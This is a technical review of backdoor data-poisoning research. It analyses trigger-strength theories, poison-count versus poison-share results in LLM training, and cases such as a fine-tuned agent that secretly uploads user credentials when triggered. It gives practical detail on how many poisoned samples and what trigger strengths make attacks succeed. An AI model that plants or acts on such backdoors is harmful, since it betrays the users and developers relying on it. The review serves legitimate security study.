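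The experiments on image datasets are also less realistic than they sound. Seddik and Seddik took pairs of classes, such as 3 and 8 from MNIST or ship and bird from CIFAR-10, and calculated their means and covariance. They then drew 10,000 artificial points from bell-shaped distributions with those values and trained the quadratic neuron and the linear model on them. The required trigger strength followed slopes close to −1/4 and −1/2, as predicted. But the data were generated to fit the theory's assumption about their shape, so the result mostly confirms the algebra. The experiments also covered poison fractions only from 1% to 36%, and the largest predicted advantages are at much smaller fractions.

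Under the theory, the two versions should have the same clean accuracy with no poison, because the detector is switched off, and a little poison should barely change that. But accuracy was 97% for the feature-learning version and 85% for the linear one on the points based on MNIST, and about 71% and 66% on those based on CIFAR-10. Something besides the detector must have differed between the two models. This unexplained difference may account for much of the most striking result, an ASR of 97% against 15% on MNIST at π = 1% and α = 1.

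In the only comparison that uses an actual neural network, Seddik and Seddik trained it in both the lazy and feature-learning regimes, on artificial data and on three image datasets. At every poison fraction, a weaker trigger was enough when the network learned features. This supports the direction of the effect, but they fit slopes only to the simpler models, so the exponents of −1/2 and −1/4 remain untested in networks. Chizat and colleagues also found that lazy training tends to make image networks worse at their ordinary task, and a worse network may be slower to learn any pattern, including a trigger.

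With a quadratic neuron, subtracting the trigger from an image should activate the backdoor almost as well as adding it, because squaring discards the sign. In a linear model, subtracting the trigger would push the image away from the target class. A deep network could behave either way, and an easy test would show whether its detector resembles the one in the theory.

### Which uneven results this could explain

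The best candidate is the difference between retraining a pretrained network and training one from scratch. On Tiny ImageNet, small patches often failed when Abad and colleagues retrained mainly the last layers, but BadNets worked when Tajalli and colleagues trained whole networks. If frozen layers prevent a network from forming a feature for the patch, the attack should need a larger patch, and the required size should rise more steeply as the poison fraction π falls. Researchers could test this by training one network both ways on the same poisoned images, with several patch sizes and values of π.

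Clean-label attacks also fit this view, since training rewards the network more for using the patch when the images are distorted. When Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data, accuracy on triggered images was 41.9% with adversarial distortion and 71.7% without it. The view would predict this gap.

The view does not yet explain much about the differences between architectures. It is consistent with BadNets working on VGG-19 and failing on MobileNetV3, but it doesn't predict which network will learn the trigger. One way to test it would be to measure how strongly each network's features respond to the trigger at the start of training and after each pass through the data. If that response grew early in VGG-19 and stayed flat in MobileNetV3, the explanation would be much more convincing. EfficientNet-B3, which learned BadNets only after the DBD defence changed its training, would be another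 good test.

Adap-Patch is harder to explain because its ASR on CIFAR-10 fell sharply when Tajalli and colleagues poisoned more of the data, though they trained only one network at each setting. In the small-π formulas of Seddik and Seddik, ASR always rises with π, with or without feature learning. These formulas may not apply to Adap-Patch, because they assume the same trigger for every input, while Adap-Patch is designed to keep poisoned images close to clean ones in the network's features. If repeated runs confirm the drop in ASR, a theory of feature learning would have to explain how more poison can stop a network from learning a trigger it can learn with less.

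## Whether a stronger trigger makes a stronger attack

Wang and colleagues conclude that a stronger trigger helps the attacker, as do Seddik and Seddik. Flynn and colleagues seemed to contradict this in May 2026, when they found that strengthening the trigger in the training data helps only up to a point, beyond which it weakens the attack.

The three theories are compatible because they describe different attackers. An attacker who edits training images can make the trigger in them as strong as they like, but the trigger at test time may be a sticker on a stop sign, which has to be small enough to go unnoticed. Flynn and colleagues therefore fix the strength of the test trigger and vary only the training strength α. The other two theories use the same strength in training and testing.

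### How a strong training trigger can backfire

Suppose a linear classifier must raise an image's score by 4 to give it the attacker's label. If the training trigger has a strength of 2, the classifier needs a weight of 2 along the trigger direction v. If the training trigger has a strength of 8, a weight of 0.5 is enough. A trigger of strength 2 on a test image then adds 4 to the score in the first case but only 1 in the second, so the attack that used the stronger training trigger fails.

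Training tends not to make the weight on the trigger larger than it needs to be. With the usual logarithmic loss, an image that the classifier already labels confidently has almost no influence on the weights, and regularisation penalises any extra weight. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that they have little further effect on the model.

A training trigger can also be too weak, because regularisation discourages the large weight it needs. Here a strength of 0.1 would require a weight of 40. That weight would also magnify every small variation of clean images along v, so training mostly leaves the poisoned images misclassified.

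### The curve and its peak

Flynn and colleagues work this out for two bell-shaped classes centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ. They assume that v is nearly perpendicular to μ, even after allowing for the shape of the data. For squared loss, the trigger alignment w·v is approximately

w·v = Aα ÷ (B + Cα²)

where

A = π × τg_vv × (1 + 2(1 − π)τg_μμ)

B = 1 + τg_μμ

C = π × τg_vv × (1 + (1 − π)τg_μμ)

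and π is the poisoned share of the whole training set. The two remaining quantities are g_μμ = μᵀRμ and g_vv = vᵀRv, with R = (λI + τΣ)⁻¹. Here λ is the regularisation strength, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that approaches 1 when there are many more training images than pixels.

These are easier to interpret when regularisation is weak and μ and v are eigenvectors of Σ. Then τg_vv is about 1 divided by the variance along v, so setting it to 1 means measuring α in standard deviations of the clean data. Setting τg_μμ to 1 puts each class centre one standard deviation from the midpoint between the classes.

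For small α, the denominator is roughly B, and the alignment grows in proportion to α. For large α, Cα² dominates and the alignment shrinks like 1/α. The alignment peaks where B and Cα² are equal, at α = √(B/C). With τg_μμ = τg_vv = 1, B is 2. If π is 5%, C is 0.05 × 1.95 = 0.0975 and the peak is at about 4.5. If π is 1%, C is 0.0199 and the peak is at about 10. So with less poison, the alignment peaks at a stronger training trigger, but its highest value falls from 0.16 to 0.07.

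For the attack to succeed, the alignment must then be large enough to move an image across the boundary. A test trigger of strength α_test adds α_test(w·v) to the average score of a source-class image, which is −w·μ without the trigger. ASR is therefore Φ((α_test(w·v) − w·μ) ÷ σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The table applies this formula to the example with π = 5%, assuming plenty of data and almost no regularisation.

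| Training strength α | Trigger alignment w·v | ASR, test strength fixed at 5 | ASR, test strength equal to α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 41% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 63% | 33% |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 76% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 61% | 94% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 39% | 97% |

The third and last columns come from the same classifiers. The third rises and falls, as Flynn and colleagues predict, while the last only rises, as in the theories of Wang and colleagues and Seddik and Seddik. When the two strengths match, the trigger's effect on the score is Aα² ÷ (B + Cα²), which increases with α and levels off at A/C.

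Flynn and colleagues prove that the alignment also peaks at a finite strength when the loss is logarithmic rather than squared, and that it then falls at least as fast as log α ÷ α. With unlimited data, the weights eventually return to what the clean images alone would have produced.

In this formula, more poison can reduce the alignment when the training trigger is very strong. But in the worked example, raising the poisoned share of the data from 0.3% to 5% never lowers the alignment by more than 1%, however strong the trigger is. Something else must therefore explain why Adap-Patch did worse on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned than with 0.3%.

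### Why clean accuracy rises

Flynn and colleagues also found that clean accuracy rises with training strength. With a very weak trigger, a poisoned image is almost an ordinary image with the wrong label, so training on it lowers w·μ, the weight the classifier gives to the real difference between the classes. A stronger trigger lets the classifier fit the poisoned images through v instead, so w·μ falls less.

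A lower w·μ does no harm by itself, since halving every weight leaves a linear classifier's answers unchanged. It does harm when training images are scarce relative to pixels. The weights then contain random errors that don't shrink along with the useful signal. For two CIFAR-10 classes, with 3,072 values per image and about 9,600 training images, the theory attributes about 20% of the variance in the scores to these errors. (The paper gives π as 5% in one place and 10% in another for this calculation.)

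The gain in accuracy is probably small in most cases. In the worked example, w·μ rises from 0.45 to 0.49. With errors making up a fifth of the variance, this increase adds less than half a percentage point to accuracy.

### The test on a deep network

The measured curves closely follow the theory for logistic regression on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles. Flynn and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on the same two classes. They added a 2×2 patch to the top left corner of some airplane images and labelled those images as automobiles, with π = 5%. They tried 20 training strengths from 0 to 1.5, kept the test strength at 0.5, and repeated the experiment on 25 random splits of the data. Clean accuracy rose with training strength, while ASR peaked and then declined.

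The results are averaged over 25 runs, so the peak is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also repeated the experiment with other test strengths to check that the shape of the curve didn't depend on the choice of 0.5. But they used only two classes, one network and one poison fraction, and the triggers were all fairly faint. A strength of 1.5, spread evenly over the patch's 12 colour values, changes each by 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens with an opaque patch, or when the network has to tell ten classes apart.

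### Mismatched triggers in practice

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reported that attacks are sensitive to differences between the training and test triggers, but it couldn't describe the relationship exactly because a trigger's appearance can change in so many ways. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, simplified the problem by changing one measure of intensity at a time, such as a patch's opacity or the strength of a warp. They trained one network at each intensity and tested it at all the others, using seven attacks and four datasets.

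The table shows some of their results for a square patch on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 and π = 5%. An ASR of about 10% here probably means the trigger had no effect.

| Training opacity | ASR, test opacity 0.2 | ASR, test opacity 0.3 | ASR, test opacity 0.5 | ASR, test opacity 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.3% | 16.9% | 21.6% | 25.9% |
| 0.3 | 89.0% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
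| 0.5 | 42.7% | 92.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 10.6% | 20.8% | 98.7% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 9.9% | 10.3% | 46.5% | 100% |

When the test patch has an opacity of 0.3, the attack success rate (ASR) rises from 16.9% to 98.7% and then falls to 10.3% as the training patch becomes more opaque. An opaque training patch, which most experimenters would call the strongest version of this attack, is therefore ineffective when the test patch is faint. When the two patches have the same opacity, ASR rises from 13.3% at 0.2 to 98.7% at 0.3 and stays close to 100% at higher opacities.

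The figures from Lin and colleagues fit the formula of Flynn and colleagues better than they fit Lin's description of the peak as falling roughly where the training and test opacities match. In the formula, the training strength with the highest alignment, √(B/C), doesn't depend on the test strength. On CIFAR-10, a training opacity of 0.3 was best for every test opacity from 0.2 to 0.5, and at higher test opacities the scores are too close to 100% to rank. For Blended with a Hello Kitty image, a training opacity of 0.07 was best at test opacities of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1.

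The lower end of the range fits less well. At a test opacity of 0.2, ASR jumps from 13.3% to 89.0% when the training opacity rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Flynn and colleagues' curve is much gentler, and alignment at two thirds of the best strength is still 92% of the maximum. The network seems to learn the patch only above a minimum strength. This would make sense if it first has to form a feature for the trigger, which a linear classifier never does.

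The experiments also support the idea that bold triggers make poisoned images easy to learn. Anti-Backdoor Learning, the defence that picks out images with a low loss early in training, found 94.6% of the poisoned images when the training patch was opaque, but only 12.9% when it was half-transparent. The test patch was opaque both times and ASR was over 99%, so the weaker training trigger made the attack harder to detect without making it less successful. Clean accuracy was lower with weaker training triggers, as Flynn and colleagues would expect, but by less than two percentage points.

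ASR falls more steeply in some networks than in others. Lin and colleagues trained several architectures with an opaque patch at π = 10%, then tested them with the patch at an opacity of 0.2. ASR was 11.0% for ResNet-18 but 70.2% for SimpleViT, a vision transformer. They attribute the difference to SimpleViT's larger size but don't test that explanation separately.

### When a stronger test trigger fails

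Strengthening the trigger only at test time usually raised the attack success rate (ASR). Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern with physical triggers, using stickers and sheets of pink plastic. Networks trained on digital triggers output the attacker's label when the physical trigger was stronger than the training trigger, but not when it was weaker.

However, a stronger trigger sometimes makes a weaker attack. EfficientNet-B0, trained with a patch of opacity 0.2, had an ASR of 100% at a test opacity of 0.4 but only 62.0% with an opaque patch. A linear classifier with two classes can't behave this way, because raising the opacity changes an image's score at a constant rate, so an image that has crossed the boundary stays across it. The network must have learned something more specific than that a brighter corner makes the target class more likely.

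Making a patch larger can also weaken an attack. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, a network trained with a patch 8 pixels wide had an ASR of 99.8% at that size and 34.1% when the patch was 24 pixels wide. Lin and colleagues explain that a large patch and a small one may share few details. In the notation x + αv, the larger patch changes v as well as α, so theories about trigger strength barely apply to this case.

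### Mixing two strengths

An attacker who doesn't know how strong the trigger will be at test time may need to train with more than one strength. Lin and colleagues measured the worst-case ASR, the lowest at any test opacity from 0.1 to 1.0. On CIFAR-10 with π = 10%, training with a single opacity of 0.4 or more gave a worst-case ASR of at most 10.61%. Using a patch of opacity 0.7 on half the poisoned images and 0.1 on the other half raised it to 92.77%. The paper's abstract attributes this figure to opacities of 1.0 and 0.1, but the detailed results list 66.98% for that pair.

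Mixing opacities during training mainly helps with the faintest patch. Training at a single opacity of 0.3 already gave an ASR above 92% at every test opacity except 0.1.

The result is still surprising because a network trained only on patches of opacity 0.1 never learned the backdoor. Lin and colleagues suggest that models learn bold triggers more easily, while faint ones carry over better to other strengths. Perhaps the bold patches lead the network to form a feature for the trigger, and the faint ones then make it weight that feature heavily. Measuring the feature's response during training, with and without the bold patches, would test this.

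### Which direction needs the least strength

The strength an attacker needs also depends on the trigger's direction. Flynn and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both favour the direction in which clean data vary least, but for slightly different reasons. Wang and colleagues want to keep triggered inputs from overlapping with clean ones. In Flynn and colleagues' formula, the direction matters only through g_vv, and a larger g_vv always gives a higher alignment. A weight along v makes the classifier's scores for clean images vary more, but this harms the classifier less if those images hardly vary along v.

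If regularisation is negligible, quadrupling the variance along v doubles the training strength at which the curve peaks and halves the peak's height. Regularisation limits the advantage of low-variance directions, because g_vv for an eigenvector with variance s² is 1 ÷ (λ + τs²). Once τs² is much smaller than λ, reducing the variance further makes almost no difference. Even in a direction along which clean data don't vary at all, g_vv can't exceed 1/λ, so a faint enough trigger will fail.

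Flynn and colleagues tested how a trigger's direction affects the attack on ResNet-18. They used triggers along 20 eigenvectors of CIFAR-10's covariance matrix, from very low to very high variance, and kept the strength at 0.5 in both training and testing. The attack worked best along low-variance directions. This is much better evidence than Wang and colleagues' comparison of existing attacks.

Even so, the advantage might disappear in ordinary training. Many low-variance patterns resemble a fine checkerboard, which becomes its own negative when shifted by one pixel. Random cropping shifts images this way, and Flynn and colleagues don't list it among their training settings. Retesting the 20 directions with cropping would show how much it matters.

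Seddik and Seddik appear to disagree with both groups. They write that a trigger can be weaker along a direction in which the data vary a lot, but their formulas imply that it must be stronger. The required strength is proportional to 1/T, where T² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v. If v is a unit eigenvector of Σ, T² is 1 divided by the variance along v, so the required strength increases with that variance.

Suppose the data have variance 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, and the classes differ along a third. The table gives the trigger strength needed for a 90% ASR at π = 1% of the source class, calculated with their small-π formulas and a clean accuracy of 93.3%.

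| Variance along the trigger | T | Strength, linear version | Strength, feature-learning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 12.5 | 3 |

The high-variance trigger has to be four times as strong in both versions. Seddik and Seddik seem to misinterpret the change of units when they argue that a trigger along a high-variance direction is already large relative to the spread of the data. A step of length 1 is only half a standard deviation when the variance is 4, but two standard deviations when it is 0.25. When the formula is read correctly, all three theories agree on the best direction.

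A high-variance trigger may still appeal to an attacker who cares most about hiding it, since it looks more like ordinary variation. Seddik and Seddik say they used the highest-variance direction in their experiments for stealth. However, that choice is hard to reconcile with their ASR of 97% on data modelled on MNIST, at π = 1% and α = 1. By their formulas, an ASR that high requires T to be about 6 or more, and so the variance along the trigger to be at most about 0.03. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, handwritten digits vary far more than this in their most variable direction. Either they scaled the images differently, or the trigger's direction was not the one stated in the paper.

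## Whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters

Most theories of Trojan attacks measure poison by π, its share of the training data. If π determines whether an attack succeeds, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned samples when the training set is ten times as large. But Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in a language model whether it trained on 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) or 260 billion.

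Estimates of risk depend on whether the number or the share matters. If an attack required 0.1% of the training text, the share used in earlier experiments of this kind, attacking the largest of these models would require about 155,000 poisoned documents of the same length.

### The 72 models

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power well, so the larger models saw more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of these eight combinations of model size and text amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

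Each poisoned document was a passage of ordinary text followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that has learned the backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured how garbled the output was by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 for every combination of model and data. With 100, the attack failed every time.

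The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold difference.

Model size can't explain all of this, because among the 600-million-weight models a smaller share of poisoned data succeeded where a larger share failed. Attacks with 250 poisoned documents in 24 billion tokens (0.00175%) succeeded, while attacks with 100 in 6 billion tokens (0.0028%) failed.

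The experiment is too coarse to show that the required number of poisoned documents is exactly constant. If the smallest model needed 101 documents and the largest needed 249, the pattern of successes and failures would be the same. So the requirement may have grown somewhat, but by no more than 2.5 times, whereas a fixed share would have required at least a 22-fold increase. The training curves give finer evidence, since with 500 poisoned documents the backdoor appeared after models of all sizes had seen similar numbers of them.

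### Language switching and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the samples. The attack success rate depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, and the share of samples that were poisoned made little difference.

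The number of poisoned samples also mattered far more than the share in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 samples in total. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, using three dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples at all three sizes.

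They summarised the Llama results with a formula, in which k is the number of poisoned samples and n the size of the dataset:

ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ)

By this formula, reaching an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned samples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers found the formula with an automated search and warn that others could fit as well. Their formula for GPT-3.5 gives 32 to 37 samples for an 80% ASR, well below the 50 to 90 they report, so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers.

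In the Llama experiment, nearly all the extra clean data were harmless instructions, and the number of harmful requests that the model learned to refuse always equalled the number of poisoned samples. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated data hardly weakens the attack, but it didn't test what would happen if a developer added a thousand refusals for every poisoned sample.

### When the poisoned samples arrive

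A network updates its weights once per batch, using the average over the samples in it. Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples in some Pythia batches. When the share was higher, the model needed more poisoned samples in total to reach a given ASR. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so some of the samples are wasted when many share one update.

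Li and Liu's results on MNIST fit this idea. With 100 poisoned images among 2,000, the attack success rate was 0.8%, but with 100 among 10,000, it was 79.2%. The poisoned share was five times smaller in the larger set, but that set takes more batches to get through, so more updates could include a poisoned image.

The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. For GPT-3.5, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

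The order of the training data can matter too. In Llama, 20 poisoned samples could plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, and fewer were needed at the end when less clean data came first. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this exception to the rule that only the count matters. They didn't see it in Pythia, where four batches of pure poison gave a high ASR at each of three points in pretraining, although the model had trained on four times as much clean text by the last point as by the first.

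Training on clean data after poisoning weakens a backdoor, but unevenly. The researchers took Pythia models with an attack success rate near 100% and continued training them on clean text. The success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had spread the poison over batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 updates. They compared only three models, which is too few to find a rule.

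Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Training on a hundred German questions with English answers brought the ASR of the language-switching GPT-3.5 below 30%. The number of poisoned samples needed to plant a backdoor may therefore be too small for the backdoor to remain until the model is released.

### Replications and a failure in 2026

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) report the most direct replication in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, as an agent that runs commands for its user. The backdoored agent also uploaded the user's credentials when the system date was in 2026. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs.

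No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%, even when poison made up almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, success was common at every amount of clean data. Near the threshold, the result depended mostly on chance, and four runs that differed only in their random seed had ASRs from 23% to 99.7%. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so a mild effect of dilution could have gone unnoticed.

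The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the attack stayed hidden, even though it didn't determine whether the model learned it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 were that selective.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 250 poisoned documents gave a 0.0% attack success rate in Qwen3 models of three sizes. They pretrained the models on the poisoned text, then turned them into command-line agents using clean data. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. The measure was generous, since a prompt counted as a success if the agent produced the command in any of 32 attempts.

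With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the results were erratic.

| Model size | Training text | π (share of training text) | ASR after all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The same number of poisoned samples gave very different results, so the number alone can't explain them. The share doesn't explain them either, since the attack was least successful on the model with the largest share. Each row of the table is a single run, and chance could account for much of the variation. When Hu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model three times with 0.1% poison, ASR ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

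The failure at 250 documents has at least two possible causes. Running a particular command in a new setting may be harder to learn than writing gibberish, or later training may have removed a backdoor that had formed. The attack success rate straight after pretraining can't distinguish between these causes, because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the tests. Souly and colleagues had left both possibilities open in 2025.

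The number of samples needed varies a great deal from one behaviour to another.

| Behaviour after the trigger | Stage poisoned | Poisoned samples needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining | More than 100, at most 250 | Souly and colleagues |
| Switch to German (GPT-3.5) | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 for 80% ASR | Souly and colleagues |
| Hidden upload of credentials | Fine-tuning | About 750 to 1,000 for 90% ASR | Pallakonda and colleagues |
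| Running an attacker's program | Pretraining, tested after later training | Far more than 250 | Hu and colleagues |

The content of the samples matters as well. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) held the model, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which examples were poisoned, and the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 3% to 80%. Hu and colleagues found an even larger effect when they used a common kind of file path as the trigger and poisoned 0.1% of the text. In their largest model, documents that described the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose gave an ASR of 92.7%, while sample conversations that demonstrated the rule gave 3.2%. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple behaviour, and it would be a mistake to use it as a general safety threshold.

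### Feature learning doesn't remove the dilution

Seddik and Seddik say their theory of the quadratic neuron explains why the number of poisoned samples needed is nearly constant. But in their model, a 20-fold drop in the share of poisoned samples requires a trigger 20^(1/4) ≈ 2.1 times as strong with feature learning and 20^(1/2) ≈ 4.5 times as strong under lazy training.

Under the theory, the dependence on π is weaker but remains. Souly and colleagues, however, used the same trigger in every model, and it worked as well in the largest model as in the smaller ones without being strengthened.

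In this model, feature learning doesn't help at all when the trigger is fixed. For small π, ASR depends on π times the fourth power of the trigger strength with feature learning, and on π times its square without. If the strength can't change, both quantities fall in proportion to π. For example, if clean accuracy is 93.3% and ASR starts at 90%, cutting π 20-fold lowers ASR to about 16% with or without feature learning, compared with 7% when there is no poison.

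In the experiments, cutting the number of poisoned documents from 250 to 100 made the attack fail in every model, while the 22-fold drop in share between models did not visibly weaken it. A theory in which only π and the trigger strength vary can't explain both results. A very strong trigger could hide the effect of a lower share, because ASR levels off near its ceiling and losing some poison there would barely reduce it. But then the 2.5-fold cut in documents should have made little difference too.

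The model also can't represent the number of poisoned samples, because Seddik and Seddik solve it for unlimited data, where any poisoned share π above zero means infinitely many poisoned samples. They leave training on a finite dataset to future work.

### Why clean data might not dilute a trigger

Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples, which would offset the dilution from their larger training sets. Hu and colleagues found support for this when they trained all three model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, which kept both the number and the share of poisoned samples constant. With the file-path trigger, ASR rose from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7% as the models grew. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a reliable backdoor took about 23 examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights and 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion.

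Research on memorisation shows both effects separately. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining text up to 256 times each. With the same number of copies, a model with 8 billion weights memorised them less well after training on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. It also memorised more than a model with 1 billion weights, and from fewer copies. If backdoors behaved this way, the two effects could roughly cancel when model and dataset grow together, as they did in the half of Souly and colleagues' runs that used the usual amount of text.

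I doubt this is the full explanation, because the runs with half and double the usual text changed only the amount of data, and the attack still worked. But those runs covered only a fourfold range, while the gap in Wei and colleagues' study was fivefold. Someone would need to train one small model on 20 or 50 times as much text to rule it out.

A trigger that never appears in clean text may also escape dilution, because training on that text doesn't penalise the model for writing gibberish after the trigger. The always-dark corner pixel in MNIST is a similar case. But a biography shares names, places and phrases with millions of other documents, and training on those keeps changing the weights that store it. That could explain why Wei and colleagues saw dilution and Souly and colleagues didn't.

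Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists alone, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Replacing the ordinary lists with general instructions removed the effect.

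Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists don't show whether the German goes with Michael or with number lists. Lists for other users settle the question. They describe this with a small regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/k + c/(a + m))

Here k is the number of poisoned examples and m is the number of closely matching clean ones. The constant a measures how strongly training resists a change in the response to the task, and c measures the same for the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 3% with no clean data, 37% with 1,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000.

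As m grows, L approaches k ÷ (k + c), which depends on the number of poisoned samples and not on their share. Granziol's formula for regularised training, π ÷ (λ + π), becomes the same expression if λ equals c divided by the size of the training set. Whether the number or the share matters therefore depends on the penalty on the weights. Clean data dilute the poison if the total penalty grows with the dataset, but not if it stays fixed.

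The regression model leaves out the optimiser and the batches. In one of Clarke and colleagues' tests, more clean data did weaken the backdoor once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. This result does not fit easily with Souly and colleagues' finding that their largest model learned the backdoor even though its training data contained only one poisoned document per billion tokens.

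The idea that a model needs a certain number of updates from poisoned documents would explain more directly why the count matters. In pretraining, a model usually sees each document once. A poisoned document moves the weights by an amount that depends on the learning rate and the batch, not on how many clean documents are still to come. If clean updates don't undo this, 250 documents move the weights about as far in a long run as in a short one. Theories stated in π mostly assume that training continues until the average loss is as low as possible, and every clean sample reduces the influence of the poisoned samples on that average.

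The learning-rate results only partly fit this explanation. If only total movement mattered, a 16-fold higher learning rate should have cut the number of samples needed 16-fold, but the reduction was 4.5-fold. Extra updates aren't always enough, either. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 lists alone for as many updates as the largest mixture had taken, the model still never answered in German.

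### Damage to general quality

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, published in September 2026, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan study how much poisoned pretraining data worsens a model's predictions of clean text. They state that they don't measure attack success. In their experiments, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly C × πᵃ, where C is a constant and the exponent a wasn't a whole number.

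They found this surprising because simple theories predict an exponent of 2. A clean model sits at a smooth minimum of the loss. Poison shifts its weights by an amount proportional to π, and near the minimum the loss increases with the square of the shift. Halder and colleagues show that a fractional exponent can arise when rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal and training limits the influence of any one example. A looser limit keeps more of the signal but also lets in more poison, and the best compromise changes with π.

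In the version they solve exactly, the exponent depends on the ratio of data to dimensions. It is q/(q + 2) when that ratio is fixed and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful, where q describes how quickly extreme examples become rare. With q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting π 100-fold reduces the damage about 16-fold in the first case and 460-fold in the second.

It makes sense that the share matters here, because this kind of poison changes the model's predictions for ordinary text and every clean document counteracts that change. A backdoor changes only what follows the trigger, so it can be strong even when the general damage is too small to measure. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

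## Whether a backdoor is a separate mechanism or a reuse of ordinary ones

A network can learn a backdoor and keep its ordinary abilities, as Hu and colleagues' models did. The backdoor could run through parts of the network that ordinary inputs hardly use, or it could run through the same parts they do, with the trigger activating those parts at the wrong time.

A backdoor can be a separate mechanism, as the one built by hand in DFBA shows, but training on poisoned data may produce a different kind. Which mechanism training produces could help explain why attacks succeed unevenly. Learning the whole route from trigger to output should take more spare capacity than learning only to recognise the trigger. If the rest of the route already exists, an attack should also be easier when the network already produces the attacker's chosen behaviour for other reasons.

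### Backdoor smoothing

Grosse and colleagues found that noise rarely changes a network's classification of an image containing the trigger, an effect they call backdoor smoothing. This seems to be evidence for a separate mechanism, because a network that responded only to the trigger would ignore noise in the rest of the image.

The effect was stronger for more successful attacks. The correlation between ASR and W, which measures how much the answers vary under noise, was −0.77 across 17 CIFAR-10 networks and −0.58 across 79 pairs of network and target class on small pictures of clothing. These figures leave out backdoors that did worse than random guessing, including 19 of the 50 pairs with the smaller trigger on the clothing pictures. The researchers stopped training the CIFAR-10 networks at about 60% clean accuracy to avoid overfitting, so the correlation might differ in fully trained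 networks.

They then tested whether smoothing can occur without a backdoor, using Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for a small pattern that makes a network put every image in one class. The patterns it found caused smoothing in both backdoored and clean networks. A clean network has no backdoor, so the pattern must act on features the network learned for its ordinary task. Smoothing therefore shows that the trigger outweighs the rest of the image, but not whether it does so through a separate mechanism or by strongly activating ordinary features.

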